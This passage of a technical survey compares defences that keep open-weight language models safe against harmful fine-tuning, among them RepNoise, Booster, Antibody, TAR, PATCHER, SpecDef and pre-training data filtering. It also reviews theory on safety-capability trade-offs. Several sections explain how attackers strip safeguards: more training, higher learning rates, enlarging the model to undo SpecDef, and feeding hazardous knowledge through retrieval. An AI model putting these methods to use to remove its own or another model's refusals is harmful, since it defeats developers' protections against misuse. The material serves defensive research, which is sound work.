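$$R_{\text{purge}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z \mid X) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $X$ is harmful text. In practice Rosati's group replaced the KL divergence with another measure that is easier to estimate, and applied it layer by layer.

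The noise term matters because a model can become bad at writing harmful answers while its inner layers still contain the information needed to write them. A little training then lets the model use that information in its output again. The table shows how harmful Llama-2-7B-Chat was, as scored by a classifier from 0 to 1, after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The two figures in each cell are for the lowest and highest of three learning rates.

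| Hardening | After 1,000 harmful examples | After 10,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.26 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

Extra refusal training before release did not make the model resist harmful fine-tuning, although similar data helps when a provider mixes it into the customer's training data. Under the stronger attacks, nearly all of RepNoise's protection came from its noise term. Rosati and colleagues also report that RepNoise preserves general capability and that the model can still learn harmless tasks. But they trained the defence on the same kind of harmful data that they used in the attack, and they claim protection against unseen types of harm only when the examples come from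 the same distribution. Other groups later tested RepNoise and found it much more fragile.

### Training against a simulated attack

A developer can also rehearse the attack. During alignment, the developer computes what harmful training would do to the current parameters and penalises the outcome:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h),$$

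where $D_h$ is a set of harmful questions and answers. The methods differ in how long the simulated attack is and what they want to be true of the model after it.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step. With $f$ for the alignment loss and $h$ for the loss on harmful answers, Booster minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

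The bracket is the amount by which one harmful step of length $\alpha$ would reduce the harmful loss. For a small step this is roughly $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, so Booster steers training towards parameters where the harmful loss is flat and an attacker's first steps reduce that loss only slightly. Each update needs three gradients instead of one. Huang and colleagues report that Booster reduced average harmful scores by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine and 20.08% compared with RepNoise, with about the same fine-tuning accuracy.

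Antibody starts from almost the same penalty. It adjusts the weight $\lambda$ at every step, adding only as much of the flattening gradient as it needs to keep making progress. It also adds a term that trains the model to give a generic refusal after the simulated step. The rest of Antibody takes place during fine-tuning. For each customer example $(x_i, y_i)$, the provider compares the probability of the wanted answer with that of a generic refusal $y_r$, and weights the example accordingly:

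$$r_i = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The sum runs over the examples in the same training batch, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A well-aligned model is more likely to refuse a harmful question than answer it, so harmful examples get small weights. The refusal term in the earlier stage helps keep those weights small even after some harmful training.

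Nguyen and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary alignment on data that was 20% harmful:

| Model and task | Harmful score: ordinary / Booster / Antibody | Task score: ordinary / Booster / Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST2 | 36.3 / 14.3 / 1.5 | 92.7 / 92.6 / 93.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, AGNews | 34.6 / 15.9 / 1.2 | 85.4 / 86.7 / 87.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.9 / 9.1 / 1.2 | 10.9 / 16.3 / 15.1 |
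| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 39.5 / 36.9 / 24.2 | 61.4 / 65.2 / 58.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 14.5 / 2.2 / 0.6 | 64.7 / 68.6 / 67.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 32.1 / 22.1 / 0.9 | 56.7 / 59.0 / 57.4 |

Safety and task performance usually rose together. The exception was AlpacaEval, whose open-ended instructions resemble harmful requests more closely than film reviews or arithmetic problems do. On AlpacaEval, Antibody lost three points of task performance and prevented less of the harm, and Booster prevented hardly any.

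The gains in mathematics should be interpreted with some caution. Booster raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.2% to 16.5% even when the data contained no harmful examples, so resistance to harmful data can't explain that gain. The ordinary baseline had been through 20 passes of alignment training, which may have damaged its mathematical ability, and flattening may have limited that damage. All of these accuracies are also far below what Qi's group reached with the chat version of the model, so the undefended model may have learned too little mathematics for a loss of accuracy from the defence to show, as in the AsFT tests.

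A developer who releases a model's weights can use only part of Antibody. On GSM8K, the flattening penalty alone lowered the harmful score from 23.9 to 13.0, with 16.0% accuracy. Weighting the training examples during fine-tuning lowered the score further to 4.4, and adding the refusal term lowered it to 1.2. Nguyen's group did not report results for the refusal term without example weighting, so it is unclear how much of the final improvement would remain if an attacker fine-tuned the model without that weighting.

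One simulated step is very short compared with a real attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate attacks of 64 steps. Their method, TAR, begins with an ordinary safeguard and then minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

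The expectation averages over several kinds of simulated attack, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe. $L_{\text{retain}}$ combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty on changes in the model's internal features, much like the one in LDIFS.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa's group rewarded a high harmful loss after the attack, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the simulated attacker soon recovered. Rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next tokens, worked better. The simulated attacker then failed throughout the attack.

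WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. After hardening with TAR, its accuracy averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 61.3% for the best rival method. TAR also held accuracy to 27.1% on chemistry and 28.6% on cybersecurity, but accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects fell by an average of 10.6 points.

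TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the hardened model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one. The hardened model also scored lower on MT-Bench, at 6.3 compared with 8.1. It may be easier to prevent fine-tuning from restoring specialised knowledge than to prevent it from removing refusals.

TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update, so longer simulations quickly become expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to lengthen them, called PATCHER. It runs a 300-step attack, records the total movement of the parameters as a vector $\delta$, and reuses that vector for the next 1,000 defence updates:

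$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers, so the model learns to refuse both as it is and with the attack added to its parameters. The cycle repeats 15 times. A theoretical bound in the paper supports this design. If the real attack lasts $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and the simulated one $T_{\text{train}}$, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

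$$\eta\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ limits the ratio of their gradients. A longer simulation shrinks the second part, and reusing $\delta$ adds only a term proportional to $\eta^2$. But the first part grows with the length of the real attack however long the simulation is.

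The main test was a full-parameter attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 20% harmful data and 80% GSM8K. The harmful scores on three sets of prompts were 56.0, 38.8 and 58.6 after ordinary alignment, and 18.2, 18.1 and 26.5 with PATCHER, while GSM8K accuracy was about the same. Booster, Vaccine and TAR all did worse than ordinary alignment on these prompts. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long to train as ordinary alignment, or 1.55 times when the attack and defence ran in parallel. Booster took 3.32 times as long, and TAR took 2.50 times as long.

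Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but going beyond 300 brought smaller gains. Protection also weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew, and it depended on the kind of harmful data. PATCHER's simulated attacks used BeaverTails, and when the real attack used a different dataset, one of the harmful scores fell only from 76.1 to 71.4. Lengthening the simulated attack therefore improves the defence most when the real attack resembles it.

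### Making harmful training break the model

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. The remaining template allows harmful training to succeed but ties it to a loss of capability:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c),$$

where $D_c$ is a set of ordinary examples. SEAM trains the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss to point in opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the harmful loss, the capability loss changes by

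$$L_c(\theta - \eta\nabla L_h) - L_c(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_h,$$

which is positive when the gradients oppose each other. The model becomes worse at ordinary tasks as it learns to be harmful. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss, so it doesn't rely on collapse alone.

SDD creates the link through its training data. It teaches the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, such as a harmless passage on another subject. An attacker has to undo that habit to get harmful answers, and undoing it is meant to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. CTRAP has the same aim but simulates an attack by taking one harmful fine-tuning step, then trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.

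In principle, these methods can leave the released model's performance unchanged, since the damage appears only after harmful training. But the model collapses whatever the trainer's intentions, so an honest developer who failed to notice harmful examples in a dataset could end up with a broken product. A defence that only kept the model from learning from those examples would do such developers less harm.

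### The limits of slowing an attacker down

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share a weakness. Each relies on a limited view of the attacker: a bounded disturbance, the representations present when the developer trained the defence, a short simulated attack, or a learned link between harm and collapse. Nothing enforces the protection after release, and with enough training the parameters can leave the region where it holds. For instance, a harmful loss that is flat around the released parameters may become steep a little further away. In their experiments, longer training made all six defences they tested less safe.

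Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, make a more general argument. They treat hardening as an attempt to increase the number of steps that training needs. For a smooth, convex loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum after roughly

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2K\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}}$$

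steps, where $K$ is the greatest curvature of the loss, $\theta_0$ the released parameters and $\theta_*$ the attacker's goal. A defender can therefore try to increase either the distance or the curvature. The distance is hard to increase, because a pre-trained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum is no more promising, since such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. That leaves curvature.

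SpecDef increases the curvature of the loss without changing the model's answers. In a one-parameter model, for example, we can replace $y = wx$ with $y = b\,a\,x$, where $a = \alpha w$ and $b = 1/\alpha$. The output is the same, but a small change in $b$ now has an effect proportional to $\alpha$, and the curvature of a squared error in $b$ grows with $\alpha^2$. When $\alpha$ is large, ordinary learning rates make training diverge, and rates low enough to be stable change the parameters too little to have a noticeable effect. SpecDef scales up the largest singular values of several weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix can stretch its input, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output.

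Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, SpecDef changed scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks by at most one point. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, attempts to restore hazardous biology knowledge to a Llama-3.1-8B model with a standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) wrecked the model within 10 to 13 steps on average. Training lasted longer with a newer optimiser, Muon, but still wrecked the model in every run once $\alpha$ reached 100,000. SpecDef has almost no drawbacks by the usual measures of safety and general capability, but it blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, so the protected model would be useless to a developer who wanted to adapt it.

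This hardening also doesn't stop a skilled attacker. If the largest singular value in the hardened model is $M$, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by making the model about $k$ times larger. For example, a value of one million falls to 100 when $k = 3$. When they hardened every layer of a 360-million-parameter model, undoing multipliers of $10^5$, $10^6$ and $10^7$ required about 4, 6 and 10 times as many parameters. Raising the multiplier tenfold therefore only modestly increases the number of parameters the attacker needs.

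They argue that, under standard assumptions about the network, only weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so this applies to any defence that works by slowing convergence. They expect flattening the loss to do no better, because a flatter loss allows a larger stable learning rate. This is a problem for Booster and the first stage of Antibody, which use flattening. They think defences that slow training can still stop people from removing safeguards by accident, and that higher training costs would deter attackers with little skill or money. Against capable attackers, they recommend looking for methods that do something other than slow training.

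### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it, which takes data as well as training steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such learning by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data. A keyword list first flags documents with at least two suspicious terms, and these documents make up under a tenth of the total. In the full pipeline, a small classifier then checks the flagged documents and removes only those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

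The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data. The strongest filter used only the keywords and removed every document they flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for the final phase. Another version also used the classifier in the final phase, which kept some ordinary science that the keywords alone would have removed.

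The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison could withstand. A later test by Rosati's group used a higher learning rate and overcame their resistance much sooner. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the biothreat knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text.

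O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. This is better evidence that the filter does little harm to performance than a stable score on a single fine-tuning task, because the researchers trained otherwise identical models with and without the filter. But the unfiltered model answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the researchers did not try to match the best models of that size. A larger model that learns more from each document might lose more when the filter removes legitimate biology. Also, only developers who can train a model from scratch can use this method.

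Filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. They did well on biothreat questions when given a passage that contained the answer, so an attacker could supply the missing knowledge through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the helpful passages.

For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. A provider could train the model without the dangerous material and give trusted researchers a database that contains it, so that legitimate biologists lose less. Filtering protects less well against the ordinary harms in datasets such as BeaverTails. A model doesn't need rare facts to write abuse or help plan a simple crime, and a developer could hardly remove everything relevant to those requests without also removing much of what makes the model useful.

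## The argument that safety and task performance must conflict

Most of the defences described so far lower task performance on at least one task or model. This may be because the methods are imperfect, but some researchers think that no single set of parameters is best for both safety and the customer's task, and that every defence therefore has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

The claim that safety and task performance must conflict is stronger than the finding that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to preserve refusals, so the damage could be avoidable. The two must conflict only if no setting of the model's parameters can match the task performance of undefended fine-tuning while keeping the model as safe as it was before fine-tuning.

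### Two losses and one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, with safety loss $L_{\text{safe}} = \theta^2$ and task loss $L_{\text{task}} = (\theta - d)^2$. Safety is best at 0 and the task at $d$. Training on a mixture that gives safety the weight $\alpha$ leads to $\theta = (1-\alpha)d$, where

$$L_{\text{task}} = \alpha^2 d^2, \qquad L_{\text{safe}} = (1-\alpha)^2 d^2, \qquad \sqrt{L_{\text{task}}} + \sqrt{L_{\text{safe}}} = d.$$

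The last equation is the frontier, the set of best possible compromises. For $d = 1$ it includes these points:

| Safety weight $\alpha$ | Parameter $\theta$ | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering one loss along this curve always raises the other. But the first step away from the task's optimum removes 19% of the safety loss and adds only 0.01 to the task loss. A defence can therefore improve safety with almost no loss of accuracy even when the two objectives conflict. The conflict would only become obvious if the defender tried to reduce the safety loss further.

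If $d = 0$, both losses are zero at $\theta = 0$, whatever the value of $\alpha$, and the conflict vanishes.

With more parameters, the conflict can vanish even if safety training and task training would each change the model. If the task loss is $(\theta_1 - 1)^2$ and the safety loss is $\theta_2^2$, the point $(1, 0)$ minimises both. In a real model, the conflict depends on how far the two sets of requirements overlap. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, expresses this overlap as an angle. If safety corresponds to one direction in the model's internal representations and capability to a set of directions, the "alignment tax rate" is the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability directions. It is 0 when the safety direction is at right angles to the capability directions and 1 when it lies in their span.

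### Bounds for two kinds of defence

Some of the researchers behind SEAL have developed a theory of the trade-off for language models. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, measure how far a model falls short of the best achievable loss. Let $D_s$ be the distribution of prompts in the original alignment data and $\mu_s(y \mid x)$ the distribution of wanted answers. The safety gap is

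$$G_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \mu_s(y \mid x)\big],$$

with both averages over the alignment data. The capability gap $G_f$ is the same quantity for the customer's data, with prompts from $D_f$ and answers from $\mu_f$.

One kind of defence limits the loss on safety data. The provider often has no access to the original alignment data, so it uses a substitute, with prompts from $\hat{D}$ and answers from $\hat{\mu}$, and solves

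$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le \epsilon_1.$$

In practice it minimises $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \hat{L}_{\text{safe}}$, which amounts to mixing in safety examples. The safety gap of the resulting model is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} + \lVert \hat{D} - D_s \rVert_{TV} + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu_s - \hat{\mu} \rVert_{TV} + \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_s \,\|\, \hat{\mu}),$$

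where $TV$ stands for total variation, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks only the first term. The other terms depend on how closely the substitute matches the original data, in its prompts and in its answers, so a provider with poorly matched safety examples can't make up for them by adding weight.

For capability, the bound is

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \in \hat{D} \cap D_f} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{\mu}(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big).$$

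The sum covers only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data, and it gives more weight to prompts whose answers differ greatly between the two. A harmful upload is an extreme case because it pairs harmful questions with compliance, while the provider's data pairs similar questions with refusals. But some of the "capability" lost to a defence in this case is the ability to answer harmful questions, which the provider wants to remove.

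Both results assume that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model can produce the wanted answers. The proof of the capability bound compares the trained model with one that gives the task answer to every task prompt and the safe answer to every other safety prompt, so a single set of parameters must be able to do both. If such parameters exist and the task and safety prompts do not overlap, the bound is zero and the defence does not reduce task performance. This is again the case in which the minima coincide.

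The other kind of defence limits the distance from the aligned parameters $\theta_s$:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert \le \epsilon_2.$$

It uses no safety data, so the similarity between datasets drops out. Instead, the bounds depend on the shape of the losses near $\theta_s$:

$$G_s(\theta) \le L_s\,\epsilon_2 + G_s(\theta_s), \qquad G_f(\theta) \le G_f(\theta_s) - \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{2L'_f}.$$

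Here $L_s$ limits how fast the safety loss can change near $\theta_s$, $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at $\theta_s$, and $L'_f$ limits the task loss's curvature. Chen and colleagues assume that both limits exist. The capability bound doesn't contain $\epsilon_2$ because it assumes that the radius $\epsilon_2$ allows a step of length $\lVert g \rVert / L'_f$. With a smaller radius, the same proof guarantees an improvement of only $\epsilon_2 \lVert g \rVert - L'_f \epsilon_2^2/2$. Shrinking the radius then reduces both the possible damage to safety and the guaranteed progress on the task.

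All four results are upper bounds on a gap, which weakens the case for an unavoidable conflict. The actual gap could be much smaller than the bound, or zero. Proving that safety and task performance must conflict would require a lower bound showing that no parameters can close both gaps at once.

### Testing the bounds

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B. They first trained the base model on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated this training as its alignment. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets under each constraint and measured the change in loss.

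The results matched the theory's predictions. The alignment gap was smaller when the substitute alignment data was Alpaca prompts with answers by GPT-4 than when the same prompts had answers from an older model, and it was smallest with Orca itself. The capability gap was smallest after fine-tuning on code edits, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and larger after fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose prompts are much like Orca's. For each dataset, as $\lambda$ increased from 0.1 to 0.9, one gap grew and the other shrank. The distance constraint preserved alignment well but held back learning more than the loss constraint did.

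However, Orca is not a safety dataset. The experiment measures how well a model remembers general instructions. It includes no harmful requests and does not count refusals. It is good evidence that two sets of instruction data can compete for the same parameters, but only indirect evidence about safety.

A frontier also depends on how the problem is formulated. Chen's loss constraint applies to an average, which can be low even when the model has become much less safe on a few prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits how often safety gets worse. In its experiments, this improved fine-tuning performance and reduced the rate of safety regressions compared with weighted and constrained baselines, so those baselines had not reached the best available compromise.

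### The safety basin

The quadratic example assumes that every step away from the safest parameters reduces safety. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four aligned models in random directions and tested each altered model on 80 harmful prompts, using a keyword rule to detect refusals. Safety stayed about the same near the original weights, then collapsed almost like a step function further out. They called the flat region the safety basin. Accuracy on three MMLU subjects peaked near the original weights and declined gradually around that peak.

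In the one-parameter example, suppose the model is fully safe whenever $|\theta| \le r$ and unsafe beyond that. If the task's optimum $d$ lies within $r$, there is no conflict. If it lies outside, the best safe model has a task loss of $(d-r)^2$. With $d = 1$ and $r = 0.6$, that loss is 0.16, and more safety training cannot lower it.

Fine-tuning on harmful data moved models out of the basin. Ten harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score on a larger set of prompts from 0.2 to 85.2, and a hundred raised it to 95.4. When Peng and colleagues added a hundred safe examples to the hundred harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin and its score was 0.2.

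Random directions make safety look too robust, though. Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in random directions, and in the AsFT experiments safety broke down much sooner along harmful directions than along the alignment direction. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a limit on how much safety can be lost when the weights move a given distance in any direction. The guarantee is stronger for wider basins. Like Chen's distance bound, it shows when safety must survive, but a model that moves further than the guarantee allows may still be safe.

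### Drift during benign fine-tuning

A theorem from 2026 does set a lower bound, but only on how much safety a model loses in ordinary fine-tuning with no defence. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, started from a common argument for optimism: safety depends on a few directions among billions, so training on an unrelated task should hardly touch them. They replied that this may be true of the first step and false later on, because the path of training bends. With $g$ for the gradient of the task loss at the start and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives, the parameters after training for a time $t$ have moved by

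$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g.$$

Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may have one. If its size, scaled by how sensitive safety is to those directions, is at least $\gamma$, the model moves into them by an amount proportional to $\gamma t^2$. Near a well-aligned model the damage grows with the square of that movement, so

$$\Delta_{\text{safety}} \gtrsim \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8},$$

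ignoring small terms. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly.

The theorem holds only early in training and depends on $\gamma$ being well above zero. Springer and colleagues did not measure $\gamma$ because doing so takes too much compute for models of this size. The theorem also counts any shift in the model's answers to alignment prompts as damage, so a model that words its refusals differently counts as damaged even if it still refuses everything.

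In the paper's experiments, the effect of fine-tuning on safety depended on the model. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 100 problems from GSM8K and had a language model grade the harmfulness of their answers to harmful prompts from 1 to 5. With LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's went from 1.11 to 1.10. Full fine-tuning raised the Llama model's score to 1.38. The LoRA result for Llama doesn't fit the paper's description of the damage as unavoidable.

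Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, directly tracked how a model's parameters drift during benign fine-tuning. They trained copies of a model on unsafe answers to find a "danger direction", and another copy on preferences for safe answers to find a "safety direction". They then projected the parameter changes from benign fine-tuning onto each direction. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, the parameters moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

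Safety often fell in two phases. When Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its projection onto the danger direction grew from 0 to about 6 while its safety score fell from 5.0 to 4.0. The projection then grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.0. One would expect this pattern from a model leaving a basin. Safety also fell further with more data. The final score was 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after training on 50,000.

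Some of the apparent drift towards danger may come from how it was measured. Wang and colleagues found the danger direction by supervised training on example answers, the same kind of training used in the benign runs, but found the safety direction by a different method. Any supervised training might therefore look somewhat dangerous on this measure. Projecting onto a direction from supervised training on safe answers would help separate drift towards danger from the effect of supervised training itself.

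But the direction did predict which examples would do harm. Wang and colleagues scored each benign example by how far it pushed the model towards danger and away from safety, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from different parts of the ranking. On Dolly, the harmful score was 71.3 for the riskiest group and 2.6 for the safest, and on Alpaca it was 50.9 and 3.3. So drift is a danger, but much of an ordinary dataset causes little of it. This comparison measured only safety, so the safest examples may also teach the model less.

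Springer's theorem and Wang's measurements concern training without a defence. They help explain why a provider needs one, but they don't show that every defence must lower task performance. Springer and colleagues themselves call for methods that track the sensitive directions as they change. In related work, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning preserves the shape of a model's loss on harmful content, which suggests that safety behaviour has moved rather than disappeared. Its method uses curvature to restore that behaviour while preserving task performance.

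### Poor training choices

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that if unsuitable settings cause much of the damage, better settings should prevent it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples per update) and numbers of gradient accumulation steps, which combine several batches into one update. When learning was slow, they trained for more passes to make sure that gentler settings didn't just mean less learning. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench.

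Replacing the usual settings with the best ones lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score after training on Dolly from 16.0 to 4.6 and raised its MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the harmful score fell from 18.5 to 8.1, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. The choice of data mattered too, since fine-tuning on 15,000 Orca examples left a harmful score of zero. General instruction data therefore doesn't always damage refusals.

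The same group proposed a running average of the weights,

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

to keep the model from changing abruptly. It lowered the harmful score on Dolly to 2.7, with an MT-Bench score of 4.33. The explanation they offer is that the average retains knowledge from the original model. With the formula as published and $\eta = 0.25$, however, the original weights would make up less than a millionth of the average after ten updates. Either the implementation differs from the formula or something else accounts for the benefit.

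The table compares usual settings, tuned settings and weight averaging after training on Dolly. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts. The last column shows scores for responses to harmless prompts from the same source, and higher is better.

| Model | Harmful score, plain requests: usual / tuned / averaged | Harmful score, WildJailbreak: usual / tuned / averaged | Harmless prompts: usual / tuned / averaged |
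|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 / 4.6 / 2.5 | 57.5 / 48.9 / 37.3 | 80.5 / 74.8 / 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 / 13.3 / 3.1 | 83.1 / 66.7 / 70.6 | 88.6 / 80.0 / 87.6 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0 / 18.3 / 1.5 | 80.0 / 65.7 / 49.4 | 82.9 / 77.6 / 78.6 |

Tuning the settings made every model safer but lowered its score on harmless prompts by five to nine points, probably through over-refusal. Weight averaging avoided most of that loss on Llama and Qwen, but not on Phi. A plain penalty on distance from the original weights did badly. On Alpaca, it left Llama's harmful score at 18.5 and cut its MT-Bench score from 4.98 to 4.13. This is a poor result for the distance constraint in Chen's theory, but it doesn't rule out a better trade-off with another method.

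Qi and colleagues found that a gradual warm-up prevented almost all the damage from harmless data in their tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run each experiment once, with fixed settings, and have seldom explored the effect of the learning rate or optimiser. Many reports of damage from harmless data may therefore reflect one poor choice of settings.

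However, Kim and colleagues have not shown that the conflict is absent. MT-Bench tests general conversation, and the original Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.3 on it in the Safe LoRA experiments. The two groups' scores may not be strictly comparable, but training on Dolly seems to have made the model less useful by this measure as well as less safe. If so, staying close to the original model would improve both scores, and the experiment could not have detected a conflict. A better test would use a task on which fine-tuning produces a large gain. Kim and colleagues also used benign training data, apart from a test with ten obedience examples.

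### Where a conflict remains

Better training settings cannot resolve the conflict when the customer's data and the provider's safety data contain different answers to the same request. A security firm might want a model that writes working exploits to test its own systems, while the provider's safety data trains the model to refuse such requests. The overlap term in Chen and colleagues' capability bound represents this conflict, as does the case $d > 0$ in the one-parameter example. The provider can relax the rule for that customer or accept that the model will do the job less well. It could also tell the model who is asking, which removes the overlap by making the prompts different.

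A conflict also remains when a task requires a larger change to the model than the defence allows. The KL penalty failed on altered arithmetic for this reason, and would have failed at any learning rate. But the task conflicted with the chosen limit on how far the model could change rather than with safety itself, and interleaving safe examples let the same model learn the task.

The theory gives no reason to expect a conflict on harmless tasks whose prompts look nothing like harmful ones, such as arithmetic or sorting news articles, provided the model has enough trainable parameters to learn the task and keep its refusals. If a defence lowers accuracy on such a task, the defence's design and settings are more likely causes.

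## The effect of the strength of the attack

Most results so far come from a single attack on each defence, with the data, learning rate and length of training fixed in advance. Researchers who think published measurements cannot yet settle the trade-off between safety and task performance often cite this limitation. Zloczower and colleagues argue that resistance at one training budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one, because the attacker picks the budget after the developer has released the model.

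The trade-off between safety and general capability depends on the strength of the attack. Hardening a model reduces its capability by the same amount whatever the attack, but the gain in safety may be large against one attacker and zero against another.

Suppose the attack budget $B$ covers training, data and search over settings, and let $A(B)$ be the set of attacks that fit it. If attack $a$ turns the released parameters $\theta$ into $a(\theta)$, the most harmful model an attacker can get is

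$$HS^*(B) = \max_{a \in A(B)} HS(a(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) - C(a(\theta)) \le \delta,$$

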